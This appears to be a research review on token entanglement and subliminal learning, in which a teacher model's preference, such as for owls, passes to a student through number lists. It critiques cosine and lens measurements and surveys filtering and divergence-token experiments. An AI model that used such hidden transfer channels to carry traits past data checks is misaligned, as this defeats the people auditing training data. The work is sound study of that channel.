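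Frequency also affects the direction of output vectors. One of Park and colleagues' concepts was the difference between common and uncommon synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". Under the ordinary inner product, this concept overlapped with many others that should be independent of it. Whitening reduced the overlap considerably.

Two output vectors may have a high cosine simply because both tokens are rare. At each training step, the standard loss pushes the correct token's output vector towards N(h) and every other token's vector away from it, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. A rare token is hardly ever correct, so its vector is almost always pushed away, and rare tokens tend to drift in a common direction. Centring removes only the part of this drift that all tokens share. "087" is probably a rarer string than "23" or "100", so a fair test would compare numbers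 of similar frequency.

### Tokens that can never come first

Some facts about output vectors are the same in every equivalent version of a model, and in one case they settle a question about behaviour without any reference to the prompt. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them; in two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Demeter and colleagues proved that a token whose output vector lies inside the hull of the others can never be the most probable next token. Such a vector is a weighted average of other output vectors, and its logit is the same average of their logits:

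u_t = Σ_i w_i u_i, with all w_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i w_i = 1,

so z_t = Σ_i w_i z_i ≤ max_i z_i for every hidden state.

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so some other token always scores at least as high. Replacing every u with Au + b leaves the weights w_i unchanged, so the result does not depend on how the model is parameterized. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* describes how to identify these tokens from a model's outputs, without the output matrix.

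If the three-token model gains a fourth token, "vole", whose vector is the average of the other three, its logit is always the average of theirs, so no prompt can make it the most likely token. Its logit is 1.93 under the neutral prompt, where "cat" has 2.8, and 1.67 under the 087 prompt, where "owl" has 3.0. Its probability still depends on the context, falling from 0.21 under the neutral prompt to 0.16 under the 087 prompt, and software that samples from the probabilities will sometimes pick it.

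Demeter and colleagues classified thousands of words as interior in models with 50 to 200 dimensions. They tuned their approximate test to flag at least 1,000 words in each model, so those counts are a poor guide to how common the problem is. Grivas and colleagues developed an exact test, which uses linear programming to search for a state that ranks a given token first. They found such a state for every token in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2. In 13 of 143 translation models, some tokens had no such state, and nearly all of these were stray characters or rare fragments. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports no tokens of this kind in two transformer language models. They are unlikely in high dimensions. With 10,000 random output vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect none above about 30 dimensions.

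"Owl" is not one of these tokens, because it ranks first when Zur and colleagues tell the model to love owls. Its output vector therefore allows it to have a probability of 1% or to rank first, depending on the hidden state. The owl effect is a graded preference of this kind. Fixed vectors might help predict its size for different numbers, but unlike in the case of "vole", they cannot determine the outcome alone.

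### Similarity across models

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, measured how closely the similarities between tokens match across models. They took the same 20,000 tokens in each model of a family, computed the cosine between every pair of token vectors, and correlated these values between models, which works even when hidden sizes differ. The correlations were high among most GPT-2 models and most Llama 3 models (1B to 70B parameters), but low among Gemma 2 models. In the Llama models with separate input and output matrices, only the output vectors gave high correlations.

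This partly provides the stability that Yao and colleagues ask for. Raw cosines could agree only because the models have similar average vectors, but Lee and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't change when the same vector is added to every token's vector. They reconstructed each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights that add up to one, and found similar weights across Llama 3 models for most tokens. However, models in the same family probably share much of their training data, so this agreement may not hold for models trained on different text.

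A high correlation over 200 million pairs can also hide differences between models in any particular pair. Languages, word types and frequency could produce that correlation even if the cosine between "owl" and "087" varied arbitrarily from model to model. Details can vary a lot even between models that differ only in their random seed. Grivas and colleagues checked three such translation models for tokens that could never come first, and their fast test left 8 tokens unresolved in one model, 3 in another and 366 in the third.

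Base models and their instruction-tuned versions agreed most closely, with correlations near 1. Chauhan and Shah chose the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B for their survey because the base version showed almost no owl effect. If the cosines for animals and numbers are as stable as the rest, the two versions have almost the same fixed geometry but behave very differently. The base model may be worse at following a system message, but that too would be a difference in how it computes the hidden state.

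## The argument that fixed output vectors explain the behaviour

The token entanglement hypothesis traces the owl effect to vectors that exist before anyone writes a prompt. Zur and colleagues present it informally, and it is easier to test as four separate claims:

1. A prompt about loving 087 raises the score of "087" as a possible next token.
2. The output vectors of "087" and "owl" overlap.
3. Because of this overlap, the prompt also raises the score of "owl".
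4. The same link carries traits through training data. A teacher that loves owls writes "087" more often, and a student that learns to write "087" more often also becomes more likely to name the owl.

Their main evidence is behavioural. In Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90% after a prompt about 23, and 12 of 18 animals became more likely after prompts about their numbers. But the results would be the same if the layers had learned a link between 23 and cats that doesn't depend on either token's output vector. Their post argues from the softmax bottleneck that output vectors overlap, but it reports no cosine similarities. According to Velmurugan, a later workshop paper by the same group found that the similarity of output vectors identifies effective numbers. Velmurugan's measurements in Llama indicate how well it does so.

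### The number's own score

Zur and colleagues measured the animal's probability after a prompt about the number, and the number's probability after a prompt about the animal. The first claim is instead about the number's logit after the prompt about the number, at the position where the model is about to name an animal. Anyone repeating the experiment could record this logit in the same run.

The size of the cat effect limits how the hypothesis could work. Suppose a single-token number raises the probability that the model names a particular animal as its favourite from 1% to 90%, which is an increase of about 6.8 in the animal's logit. If the number itself starts with a probability of one in a billion, its logit can rise by about 23 before it overtakes the animal as the most likely answer. If the hidden state moves only along the number's output vector, and the number's and animal's output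 vectors are equally long, their cosine must therefore be at least 6.8/23, or about 0.3. That is 19 times the standard deviation for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. With a smaller cosine, the model would answer with the number instead of the animal.

The argument is even harder to apply to the real example, because Qwen models split numbers into digits, so "23" has no output vector of its own in the model that produced the 90%. An explanation based only on the vectors for "2" and "3" would predict the same effect from 32 as from 23, since both contain the same digits. A better explanation would have to include how the layers combine digits in order.

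Overlap should also work equally well in both directions, because u_owl · u_087 is the same whichever token the prompt mentions. Velmurugan's forward and reverse scores had a correlation of only 0.109 in Llama 3.1 8B. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks, because the forward score is the number's log probability, which partly reflects how common the number is. Subtracting each number's score after a neutral prompt would give a fairer test of symmetry.

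### How well similarity predicts the animal's score

For each animal, Velmurugan computed the cosine between the animal's output vector and the output vector of each of Llama's 1,110 number tokens. Velmurugan then correlated these cosines with the reverse scores, which are the log probabilities of the animal after prompts about each number. For the owl, the correlation is close to 1 if ranking the numbers by cosine gives the same order as ranking them by how likely Llama is to name the owl after a prompt about each one.

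A positive correlation could also arise without particular animals being linked to particular numbers. For example, prompts about common numbers might favour animals in general, and the vectors for common numbers might also resemble animal vectors in general. To control for this, Velmurugan correlated the owl's scores with the cosines for each of 17 other animals, then subtracted the average of these correlations from the correlation between the owl's scores and its own cosines.

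| Average over 18 animals | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the animal's own cosines | 0.188 | 0.108 | −0.080 (−0.127 to −0.035) |
| The same, minus the average for other animals' cosines | 0.155 | 0.046 | −0.109 (−0.164 to −0.060) |

In the 8B model, most of the correlation is specific to the right animal. In the 70B model, the wrong animals' cosines give an average correlation of 0.062, more than half of the 0.108 from the right animals' cosines. Subtracting the wrong-animal average may slightly underestimate the animal-specific correlation, since animals such as lions and tigers probably have similar output vectors, and a real link between a number and lions would also show up in the tiger's cosines.

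These correlations are small, accounting for about 3.5% of the variance in the 8B model and 1.2% in the 70B model. These figures are squared average correlations, which slightly understate the average share of variance, and some animals will be above that average. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a number with an above-average cosine has a 56% chance of an above-average effect on the animal in the 8B model and a 53% chance in the 70B model, compared with 50% by chance. Measurement noise can't explain why the correlations are so small, because the 8B correlation changed by less than 0.001 when Velmurugan repeated the run on different hardware.

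A low correlation across all numbers does not rule out a strong link for a few of them. A correlation is the average product of two standardised scores. Ten numbers that were three standard deviations above the mean on both cosine and effect would contribute 10 × 9 / 1,110, or about 0.08, even if the other 1,100 showed no relationship. This might reconcile Velmurugan's figures with the workshop finding that similarity identifies effective numbers, since Zur and colleagues were interested in the most effective ones. Plotting effect against cosine for a few animals would show whether a few numbers have such a link.

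Raw cosine may also be a poor measure of the relevant overlap, and centred or whitened cosines might do better. When an animal's name has several tokens, Velmurugan's measure averages the output vectors of the whole name but scores only the first token, which is a mismatch. A better measure might therefore explain more than the 3.5% that this one does.

The drop from 8B to 70B is fairly robust within these two models. It occurred for 14 of the 18 animals, and it remained, at −0.065 (interval −0.124 to −0.003), when Velmurugan used only 256 of the three-digit numbers. But the intervals come from resampling animals, so we can't infer from them whether larger models in general have weaker correlations.

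The bottleneck argument might even predict that overlaps between output vectors explain less in Llama 70B than in 8B. The larger model has twice as many dimensions for the same vocabulary, so accidental overlaps should be smaller. But if those overlaps were the main cause of the owl effect, the effect should shrink too. The nearest thing to a test is the agreement between forward and reverse scores, which went from 0.109 in 8B to 0.085 in 70B. The interval includes no change, so this doesn't settle whether the effect shrinks.

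### The same vectors before and after instruction tuning

Chauhan and Shah compared the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, trained only to continue text, with the instruct version, trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The two models have nearly the same output vectors, with a correlation of 0.979 between corresponding entries of their output matrices. For each of 20 animals, Chauhan and Shah checked whether any of the numbers they tested raised the animal's probability. They found such a number for 18 animals in the instruct model and for one in the base model.

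A correlation of 0.979 corresponds to an angle of about 12 degrees between the old and new vectors, so instruction tuning could still have moved particular pairs closer together.

If the overlap between "owl" and "087" is the same in both models, it cannot explain why only one of them responds, but it may still explain which numbers work in that model. Suppose a prompt moves the final state a distance m along the number's output vector, and each unit of distance raises the logit of "owl" by 0.3 for 087 and by 0.1 for 088. If m is 0 in the base model, neither number has any effect. If m is 20 in the instruct model, the logit rises by 6 for 087 and by 2 for 088. The difference between the models then comes entirely from instruction tuning, which changed m, while 087 has a larger effect than 088 only because its fixed vector overlaps more with that of "owl".

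Chauhan and Shah conclude that the geometry is necessary but not sufficient for the effect. Their comparison shows that it isn't sufficient, but it can't show that it is necessary, because both of their models have the overlap. Testing that would require removing the overlap and seeing whether the effect disappears. Chauhan and Shah call their account of where the effect comes from suggestive, because they didn't intervene inside either model and tested only one size of Llama.

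The two counts also need care because the 18 includes weak cases. The best number for cats raised their probability by a factor of 1.5, and the best for elephants by a factor of 1.9. Chauhan and Shah elsewhere list both animals as having no entanglement in either model. Their stronger examples, such as hawks at 452 times the baseline and zebras at 132 times, are much harder to dismiss, even given the problems with ratios.

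The count of one in the base model is harder to interpret. A ratio below 1 for an animal's best number means that the system message lowered the animal's probability whichever of the tested numbers it named. A general side effect could do that. For instance, the message might make the base model more likely to repeat the number, which would take probability away from every animal. Some numbers could still reduce "owl" much less than others, in the order that their cosines predict. Velmurugan's correlation would detect such an order, because subtracting the same amount from all of an animal's scores leaves the correlation unchanged. Running it on the base model would show whether the fixed vectors have any influence there. It would also avoid a possible problem with the choice of numbers. Chauhan and Shah tested the numbers that rose most after a prompt about each animal, and if they picked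 them with the instruct model, the base model was tested on numbers selected for a different model.

Chauhan and Shah acknowledge a more ordinary explanation for the gap between the models. A base model may not treat "you love 087" as an instruction, while the instruct model does. The difference would then come from the instruct model's general ability to follow instructions and would not require a mechanism specific to preferences.

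A proposed control uses a neutral system message, such as "the number is 087", to distinguish between two explanations for the difference between the models. If instruction tuning created circuits that respond to talk of preferences, this message should not make any animal more likely. If the difference comes from instruction-following in general, the gap between the two models should be the same as before.

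A rise in "owl" after the neutral message would count strongly against a special role for preferences. The opposite result seems less decisive than they suggest, because "the number is 087" contains no request, and a model that is good at following instructions might ignore it. As a cruder check, I would also tell the base model that it loves owls and see whether it names the owl. If it doesn't, the system message has little influence on that model, and its failure to respond to 087 is not evidence about output vectors.

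### Entangled tokens in the training data

The fourth claim extends the link from prompts to training. An owl-loving teacher is only slightly more likely to produce "087", but the difference can show up over about 30,000 samples. Zur and colleagues compare this process to statistical leakage, in which a student recovers a teacher's random labels from the teacher's full probabilities. A large enough sample of outputs can approximate those probabilities.

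Part of the evidence offered for the claim is that three named animals respond to both prompting and training, and three respond to neither. But 12 of the 18 animals respond to prompting and 7 to training, so even if the two were independent, we would expect 12 × 7 / 18, or about 4.7, animals to respond to both and about 3.7 to respond to neither. The six named examples are therefore no evidence of a common cause.

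The frequencies of numbers in the training data are better evidence. Zur and colleagues counted each animal's entangled tokens in the lists that Qwen-2.5 7B had written with preferences for various animals. For most animals, these tokens were more common in the animal's own lists than in the others, often by enough to identify the teacher's preferred animal. They had found the tokens in a different context, by asking for a favourite animal, so something about the preference does carry over into writing numbers. Token counts failed to identify a few animals, such as the elephant, for which training also had limited success.

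This shows that the teacher leaves a trace, but not that the student learns from it. Entangled tokens usually have low probabilities, so Zur and colleagues tested their role by letting the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, sample only tokens with a probability above 5%. The students' rate of picking up the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28%. The fall suggests that unlikely tokens matter, but the filter removed all of them, not just the entangled ones. Because some students still picked up the preference, Zur and colleagues conclude that either some entangled tokens are more probable than expected or there is more than one mechanism.

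The effect of such filters also seems to vary by animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied how much randomness the teacher used to write its lists. For cats, transfer was strongest when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, so that unlikely tokens never appeared, but for eagles transfer was stronger with more randomness.

### Removing the entangled tokens

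Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, tested the entanglement account against its rivals. If entangled numbers carry the preference, deleting them from the training data should weaken the transfer. If the preference leaks through random sampling, a teacher that always writes its most likely token should not pass it on. They concluded that transfer needs neither global token entanglement nor leakage. According to Blank and colleagues, the key result is that transfer persists when the student trains only on tokens that are not entangled.

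They also considered shuffling the numbers, which keeps every number in the data and changes only where it appears. If specific numbers carry the preference, shuffling should not reduce transfer. Cloud and colleagues had already tried this in their original work on subliminal learning, and transfer dropped drastically whether they rearranged whole numbers within each reply or across replies. How often "087" appears is therefore not enough to explain transfer, and its position must matter too.

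Schrodi and colleagues attribute the transfer to divergence tokens. To find them, they take a list written by a teacher that prefers cats and check, at each position, whether a teacher with a different favourite animal would have predicted the same token. The teachers disagree at roughly 5–18% of positions, and the tokens there are the divergence tokens. Students trained only on these positions still acquired the preference for cats, while students trained on all the other positions acquired little or none of it. The other teachers are used only to identify the positions, and the student never trains on their output.

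A token can be both a divergence token and an entangled token. If loving owls makes a teacher more likely to write "087", that teacher will tend to disagree with a cat-loving one at the positions where "087" and another token are almost equally likely. Schrodi and colleagues reject only "global" entanglement, in which each animal is linked to the same list of tokens in every context. Their test does not rule out links between tokens that exist only in some contexts, but the output vectors alone could not predict such links.

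Other findings point towards the layers as the explanation. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that training a single early layer is sufficient for transfer, and that small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppress it. Neither training only an early layer nor paraphrasing the prompts changes the student's output vectors.

Nief and colleagues provide an especially clear case in which transfer varies while the output vectors stay fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, using adapters of different ranks (roughly, sizes) on the attention and feed-forward matrices. Before this training, the model named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. Afterwards, the rate was 1.0% for students with rank-2 adapters, 50.4% for rank 32, and 22.0% for rank 256. All these students were trained and tested with Qwen's default system message, which identifies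 the model as Qwen. When Nief and colleagues deleted the message before testing, the rate for rank 32 fell to 12.9%. As in the comparison between base and instruct models, fixed vectors can't explain these differences, although they might help explain why the preference is for wolves.

It is unclear how far this applies to the Llama models in which Velmurugan measured cosines. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues report some in the 8B version.

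Blank and colleagues raise a different objection, that what the student learns depends on the question. A student that has acquired a preference for cats never outputs "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal. If training had only strengthened a fixed link that raises the logit of "cat", we might expect "cat" to become more common in those answers too.

Their own explanation is that a system message about loving cats shifts the teacher's hidden states in a consistent direction, and that training on the teacher's lists gives the student a similar shift. For 16 animals, they added the teacher's shift to an untrained model and recorded how often that model named the animal. In Qwen, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how often trained students named the animal, and none of the four animals with a rate of zero transferred in training. Velmurugan later compared several predictors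 on one set of student results and obtained 0.77 for the shift and 0.56 for cosine. The comparison slightly favours the shift, because testing the shift involves running the model and observing its answers, which is close to the outcome being predicted.

The output vectors could still play a smaller role in training. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) edited the vectors and found that their overlap carries some of the transfer through number lists, though probably not most of it. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* describes a case in which both accounts hold in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The teacher was biased towards a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The geometry of entanglement predicted which letters would transfer most strongly, and masking the divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter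 of its size, within the range of noise. The prediction rests on very few cases, because a multiple-choice question has only a few answer letters. The two findings are compatible, because the divergence tokens could supply the training signal while the output vectors influence how strongly that signal affects each letter.

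## Reading an answer from a hidden state

Cosines between output vectors explain little of how strongly different numbers favour an animal, so the next step is to examine what the layers do with the prompt. One way is to test whether the hidden state after each layer already predicts how strongly the model will favour the owl.

The result depends heavily on how one reads the hidden state. Before the first layer, the state at the number's own position is the input vector for "087". Each of Llama's 1,110 number tokens has a different input vector, so a lookup table could match each one to the right score for "owl", although the model has not computed anything yet. At the last position before the answer, the state before the first layer is the vector for "the", so no method of reading it could recover anything about the owl effect.

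Readability is therefore how well a specified reader can recover an answer from a hidden state. If we say that a state "contains" the answer without naming the reader, we leave open how much of the computation the reader performed.

### The model's own output vectors as a reader

Velmurugan uses a reader that needs no training, the fixed-head readout. It applies the model's final normalisation and the animal's output vector to an intermediate hidden state:

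q_ℓ,p(a) = u_a · N(h_ℓ,p),

where a is the animal, ℓ the layer and p the token position. This is the logit the animal would get if the model skipped all its remaining layers. After the last layer there is nothing left to skip, so q is the actual logit. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 as the "logit lens".

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the readout assumes a concept in a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output. Training doesn't enforce this. Suppose the last layers of the three-token model turn every state a quarter-turn anticlockwise. To end at (1, 1) after the 087 prompt, the state before the turn must be (1, −1). Reading that earlier state gives "owl" a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, and gives "cat" and "dog" 2 each. The owl comes last, even though the model will rank it first. The turn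 is the same for every prompt, so it adds no information about the number. The state before the turn already contains everything that favours the owl, but in a format that doesn't match the output vectors.

Real models do something like this to varying degrees. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that the statistics of hidden states differ more the more layers separate them. It also reports that the readout is unreliable in early layers, favours some tokens regardless of the prompt, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. Velmurugan's analysis compares numbers within one animal, so a constant bias towards "cat" would not harm it, but a mismatch in format would.

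The mismatch can also differ between models that do the same task. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested multimodal models. The fixed-head readout found a clear signal in three of them. In three others it found almost nothing at any layer, although trained probes decoded the signal with 83–99% accuracy. When the fixed-head readout gives different results for two models, they may differ in how they store an answer rather than in whether they have one.

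### Learning a translation between layers

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

q_ℓ(a) = u_a · N(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

The matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ translate the hidden state into the format of the last layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes fitting them by minimising the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. In the three-token example, the best A is the quarter-turn, and the lens returns the correct logits of 3, 2 and 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's A would have about 16.8 million entries.

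The correction can make a large difference. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a 12-layer model whose units are meant to be easy to interpret. In the middle layers, the fixed-head readout was about 5–8% accurate, while a tuned lens was 30–36% accurate. The model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The fixed-head readout showed the steps from "best" to "worst" only in the last three layers, but the tuned lens showed a unit promoting "worst" about six layers earlier.

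But the tuned lens learns to predict the model's final answer, so it can take a step that the model has not yet taken. For example, it may translate a state that records only "best of times" as "worst", because the two go together in ordinary text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the fixed-head readout does. It doesn't always skip them. In Oskin's example, one unit in the middle of the network decoded as "opposite", which looks like a real intermediate step. About 35% of the model's feed-forward units matched no recognisable category of words under either lens.

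A newer method, the Jacobian lens, replaces the fitted matrix with an average of derivatives. It calculates how a small change in the hidden state at layer ℓ would change the final state, averages this over many prompts and positions to get a matrix J_ℓ, and reads u_a · N(J_ℓ h_ℓ). The fixed-head readout is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix. As Barez and colleagues explain, the Jacobian lens estimates which words a state makes the model more likely to produce, including later in the text, so it can show intermediate steps that the tuned lens misses. It is most informative in the middle of a network (about 38–92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5) and noisy in earlier layers. It also reads one token at a time, so an answer like "sea turtle" would be awkward to read.

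I expect a tuned lens fitted to ordinary text to be fairly safe for the owl effect, because such text contains few prompts about loving 087 from which the lens itself could learn the association. Velmurugan used only the fixed-head readout.

### Training a probe

A trained probe gives up the output vectors altogether. The simplest kind is a linear formula,

ŷ = w · h + b,

whose weights w and constant b a researcher fits to examples. To read the owl's score, one would collect the hidden states after several hundred number prompts, fit the formula to the scores that followed, and test it on numbers left out of the fitting. A linear probe assumes that the score varies along a straight direction in the space of hidden states. More flexible probes, such as small neural networks, drop that assumption, but they can also compute more of the answer themselves.

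Even a linear probe has 4,097 parameters in Llama 3.1 8B, and there are only 1,110 number tokens. Without some penalty on large weights, it could almost certainly fit any 1,110 scores exactly, including random ones, so only its predictions for held-out numbers are informative.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, compared probes with the fixed-head readout while Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers, writing the sum one digit at a time. Up to layer 23 of 36, neither method could identify the next digit. At layers 24 to 29, linear probes were right more than 90% of the time (a figure caption says more than 80%), while the readout's accuracy stayed low. The readout caught up from layer 30.

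They conclude that the model has computed the digit by about layer 24 and converts it to the output format only later, much as in the quarter-turn example. This seems broadly right, though the scoring may exaggerate the gap. The probe selects from ten digits, whereas the readout projects the state into the whole vocabulary, where the right digit can score higher than the other nine but lower than an unrelated token. The probe might also be doing part of the calculation itself, although a linear formula can do only a limited amount.

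Probes on the final hidden state recovered the digit the model was about to write with 98.8% accuracy and the correct digit with 94.9%. So different probes can read different answers from the same vector. The model's own output vectors would, by definition, predict the digit it writes every time, so a trained probe is not always more accurate. The second figure is high partly because the model usually gets the digit right anyway. When Wen and colleagues replaced the model's digits with a more flexible probe's predictions of the correct ones, they fixed only about 32% of the model's errors.

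*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a study of counting, reports an even larger gap. Probes recovered the count almost perfectly (R² of 0.997), while the fixed-head readout was right at most 23.4% of the time on the same states. However, those states were averages over several token positions, which the model never holds at any one position. At the last token, where the model answers, the readout's accuracy peaked at 41.6%, slightly above the 38.6% for the model's final output.

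### A readability curve over depth

A readability curve plots how well one reader does at each layer. For the owl, Velmurugan takes q at the last position before the answer for every number prompt and correlates these values with the owl's reverse scores. Each point on the curve is this correlation averaged over all 18 animals. The horizontal axis is relative depth, so the 32 layers of the 8B model and the 80 layers of the 70B model both run from 0 to 1.

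The area under the curve is its average height. Suppose the correlation is 0 at the start and after a quarter of the layers, 0.1 halfway, 0.6 after three quarters and 0.9 at the end. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

0.25 × (0 + 0.05 + 0.35 + 0.75) ≈ 0.29.

A curve that stayed at 0.29 would have the same area, so the area alone can't distinguish a strong late signal from a weak constant one.

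The right-hand end of Velmurugan's curve should be high almost by construction, because q there is the animal's logit and the reverse score is that same logit minus a term that depends on the whole vocabulary. The two can differ only in how that term varies from number to number, so the informative part is how early the curve rises.

The curve rises late in both models. The area under it is 0.259 in the 8B model and 0.269 in the 70B model. The 8B curve reaches half its final height at a relative depth of 0.719 (layer 23 of 32), and the 70B curve does so at 0.738 (layer 59 of 80). For comparison, a curve that jumped from 0 to 1 at a relative depth of 0.74 would have an area of 0.26.

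The 70B model has the larger area, which suggests earlier readability, but it takes longer to reach half height. Both differences are small. The interval for the change in area runs from −0.028 to +0.045. With only 256 of the three-digit numbers, the estimate was +0.034, and its interval (−0.005 to +0.072) barely included zero. The data are therefore compatible with a modest shift towards earlier readability in the larger model, and they don't show that the two curves are the same.

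A depth of about 0.72 is also only an upper limit on when the relevant information reaches the answer position. In the addition study, the readout lagged behind a linear probe by about six layers, a sixth of the network. Llama could have a similar lag, and it could be longer in one model than in the other. The readout also doesn't show whether the state controls the answer at a given depth. Testing that requires replacing the state.

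At the number's own position, the area is close to zero (0.051 in the 8B model and 0.036 in the 70B model). These states still carry information about the owl effect, because they identify the number and a lookup table could map the number to the effect. But the output vectors at that position score possible continuations of "You love 087", and a full stop is a more likely continuation than "owl". The low area shows that the model does not convert 087 into something owl-like, in the format of its output vectors, before passing it to later positions.

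### Following an animal and its numbers through the layers

One small experiment used the fixed-head readout to test the opposite direction, whether a prompt that names an animal affects the logits of its entangled numbers. The researcher used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, ten animals, and the five most entangled numbers for each animal in the data that Zur and colleagues released. At every layer, the researcher subtracted the readout after a neutral prompt from the readout after a prompt about loving the animal, then fitted a straight line to these differences. The average slope was 0.18 for the animals (standard deviation 0.08) and 0.03 for the numbers (0.04). Relative to the neutral prompt, the animal's logit rose through the layers while the logits of its numbers barely changed.

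The researcher took this as a sign that the numbers are not entangled with the animals. I am less sure. If the state moves along the animal's output vector, and the number's output vector has the same length, the number's slope divided by the animal's slope should equal the cosine between the two vectors. Here that is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, which would be a remarkably high cosine for unrelated tokens. A nearly flat line for the numbers is therefore roughly what I would expect from mild entanglement, although a shift common to all tokens could also produce it.

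The choice of numbers has a more basic problem. In the released data, the peacock prompt's effect on number tokens is a rise of 9. A steady rise of that size over the 1B model's 16 layers would have a slope of about 0.56, and even a sudden jump at the last layer would give almost 0.2. The observed slopes average 0.03 and vary little, which is hard to reconcile with such a rise. The researcher assumed that the 1B and 8B models have the same entangled numbers, and the released figures may well come from a different model than the one in the experiment. The researcher did the work in a single night and describes the results as only suggestive.

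### The output vector that both measures share

The cosine cos(u_a, u_n) and the readout u_a · N(h) both contain the animal's output vector, so they are not independent measurements. Suppose that, after a prompt about the number n, the normalised state has a component of size m along that number's output vector, plus a remainder r:

N(h) = m u_n + r, so q(a) = m (u_a · u_n) + u_a · r.

The first term is the fixed geometry again, multiplied by m. If the state largely repeats the number from the prompt, the readout will agree with the cosine for that reason alone, and the agreement won't count as a second piece of evidence. A poor choice of u_a would also weaken both measures at once. (For animals with multi-token names the overlap is only partial.)

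Part of the ambiguity that affects cosines also affects the readout. Where the gain is stored makes no difference, since N already includes it. But adding a vector b to every output vector adds b · N(h) to every readout, and this amount varies with the prompt. In the three-token model, adding (3, 0) to every output vector turns the owl's vector into (4, 2). Its readout is then 4 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 6 after the neutral prompt and 4 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 6 after the 087 prompt. The owl's readout is the same after both prompts, although its probability still rises from 0.234 to 0.705.

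The shift is easy to cancel, either by subtracting the average readout of the other animals or by converting the readouts into log probabilities. A readability curve built either way would describe the model rather than an arbitrary feature of how its weights are stored.

### What fixed word vectors already provide

Researchers often take a successful probe as evidence that a model has worked out what the probe predicts. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-2 to predict where places are and when historical figures died. They described such representations as basic ingredients of a world model. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much of this information one can recover without any model reading the names.

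The test uses static word vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText), which give each word one vector whatever its context. These earlier methods derive the vectors from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors and fitted the same kind of linear probe to the same places and people. The static vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50–0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42–0.57. Presumably this works because the names of places in one region, or of people from one period, appear near similar words.

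Static vectors also did well at identifying emotions. Barenholtz used stories about twelve emotions, written by another language model that was told not to name the emotion. The stories could still contain related words, as a story about grief does. On new topics, the averaged vectors picked the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for a uniform guess. Given one story about the target emotion and one about a different emotion, they ranked the target story higher 84–88% of the time.

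So decoding alone does not show contextual computation, but the comparison with static vectors indicates that Llama-2 does some. Its hidden states gave an R² of about 0.88 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, well above the static vectors. Averaging the model's input vectors over a name did no better than GloVe and the other static vectors, so the improvement must come from the layers. Most of the improvement comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Guessing the average location of the places in the correct country would give an R² of at least 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2 ordered places only weakly (correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude), though the static vectors barely ordered them at all.

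Barenholtz also measured how much of the probe's success depends on information that the two sources share. Barenholtz used a linear map to predict Llama-2's hidden states from static vectors, then subtracted the predictions from the hidden states. This removed a third or less of their variance, but the R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. The R² barely changed when the subtraction instead removed as much variance along random directions or used static vectors that belonged to the wrong places.

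This objection is weaker for the owl effect in one respect, because any information about the number that a probe can read at the answer position must have arrived there through attention. But that information might be only the number's identity. The probe could then learn from its training examples which numbers go with owls, and succeed even at a layer where the model had not yet made that connection.

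### Confounds and controls

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems for each of three kinds of reasoning: deductive (applying rules), inductive (generalising from patterns) and abductive (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but it was probably detecting task format instead. Each kind of problem came from a different benchmark, with its own vocabulary and layout, and the abductive problems offered two possible answers while the others offered four.

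The researchers then removed from the hidden states whatever they could predict linearly from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three categories, and they concluded that format explained the whole result. But accuracy would have fallen whether or not the model represents the kind of reasoning. Every deductive problem came from one benchmark, which contained only deductive problems, so removing the benchmark's identity also removed the kind of reasoning. The study shows that the original 100% accuracy is uninformative, but it can't show that the model lacks a representation of reasoning.

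The probe was still nearly perfect when the comparison included only the two benchmarks with four options, because the benchmarks differ in subject and style as well as layout. A better experiment would use deductive and inductive problems written in the same format on the same subjects, or train the probe on one set of benchmarks and test it on others.

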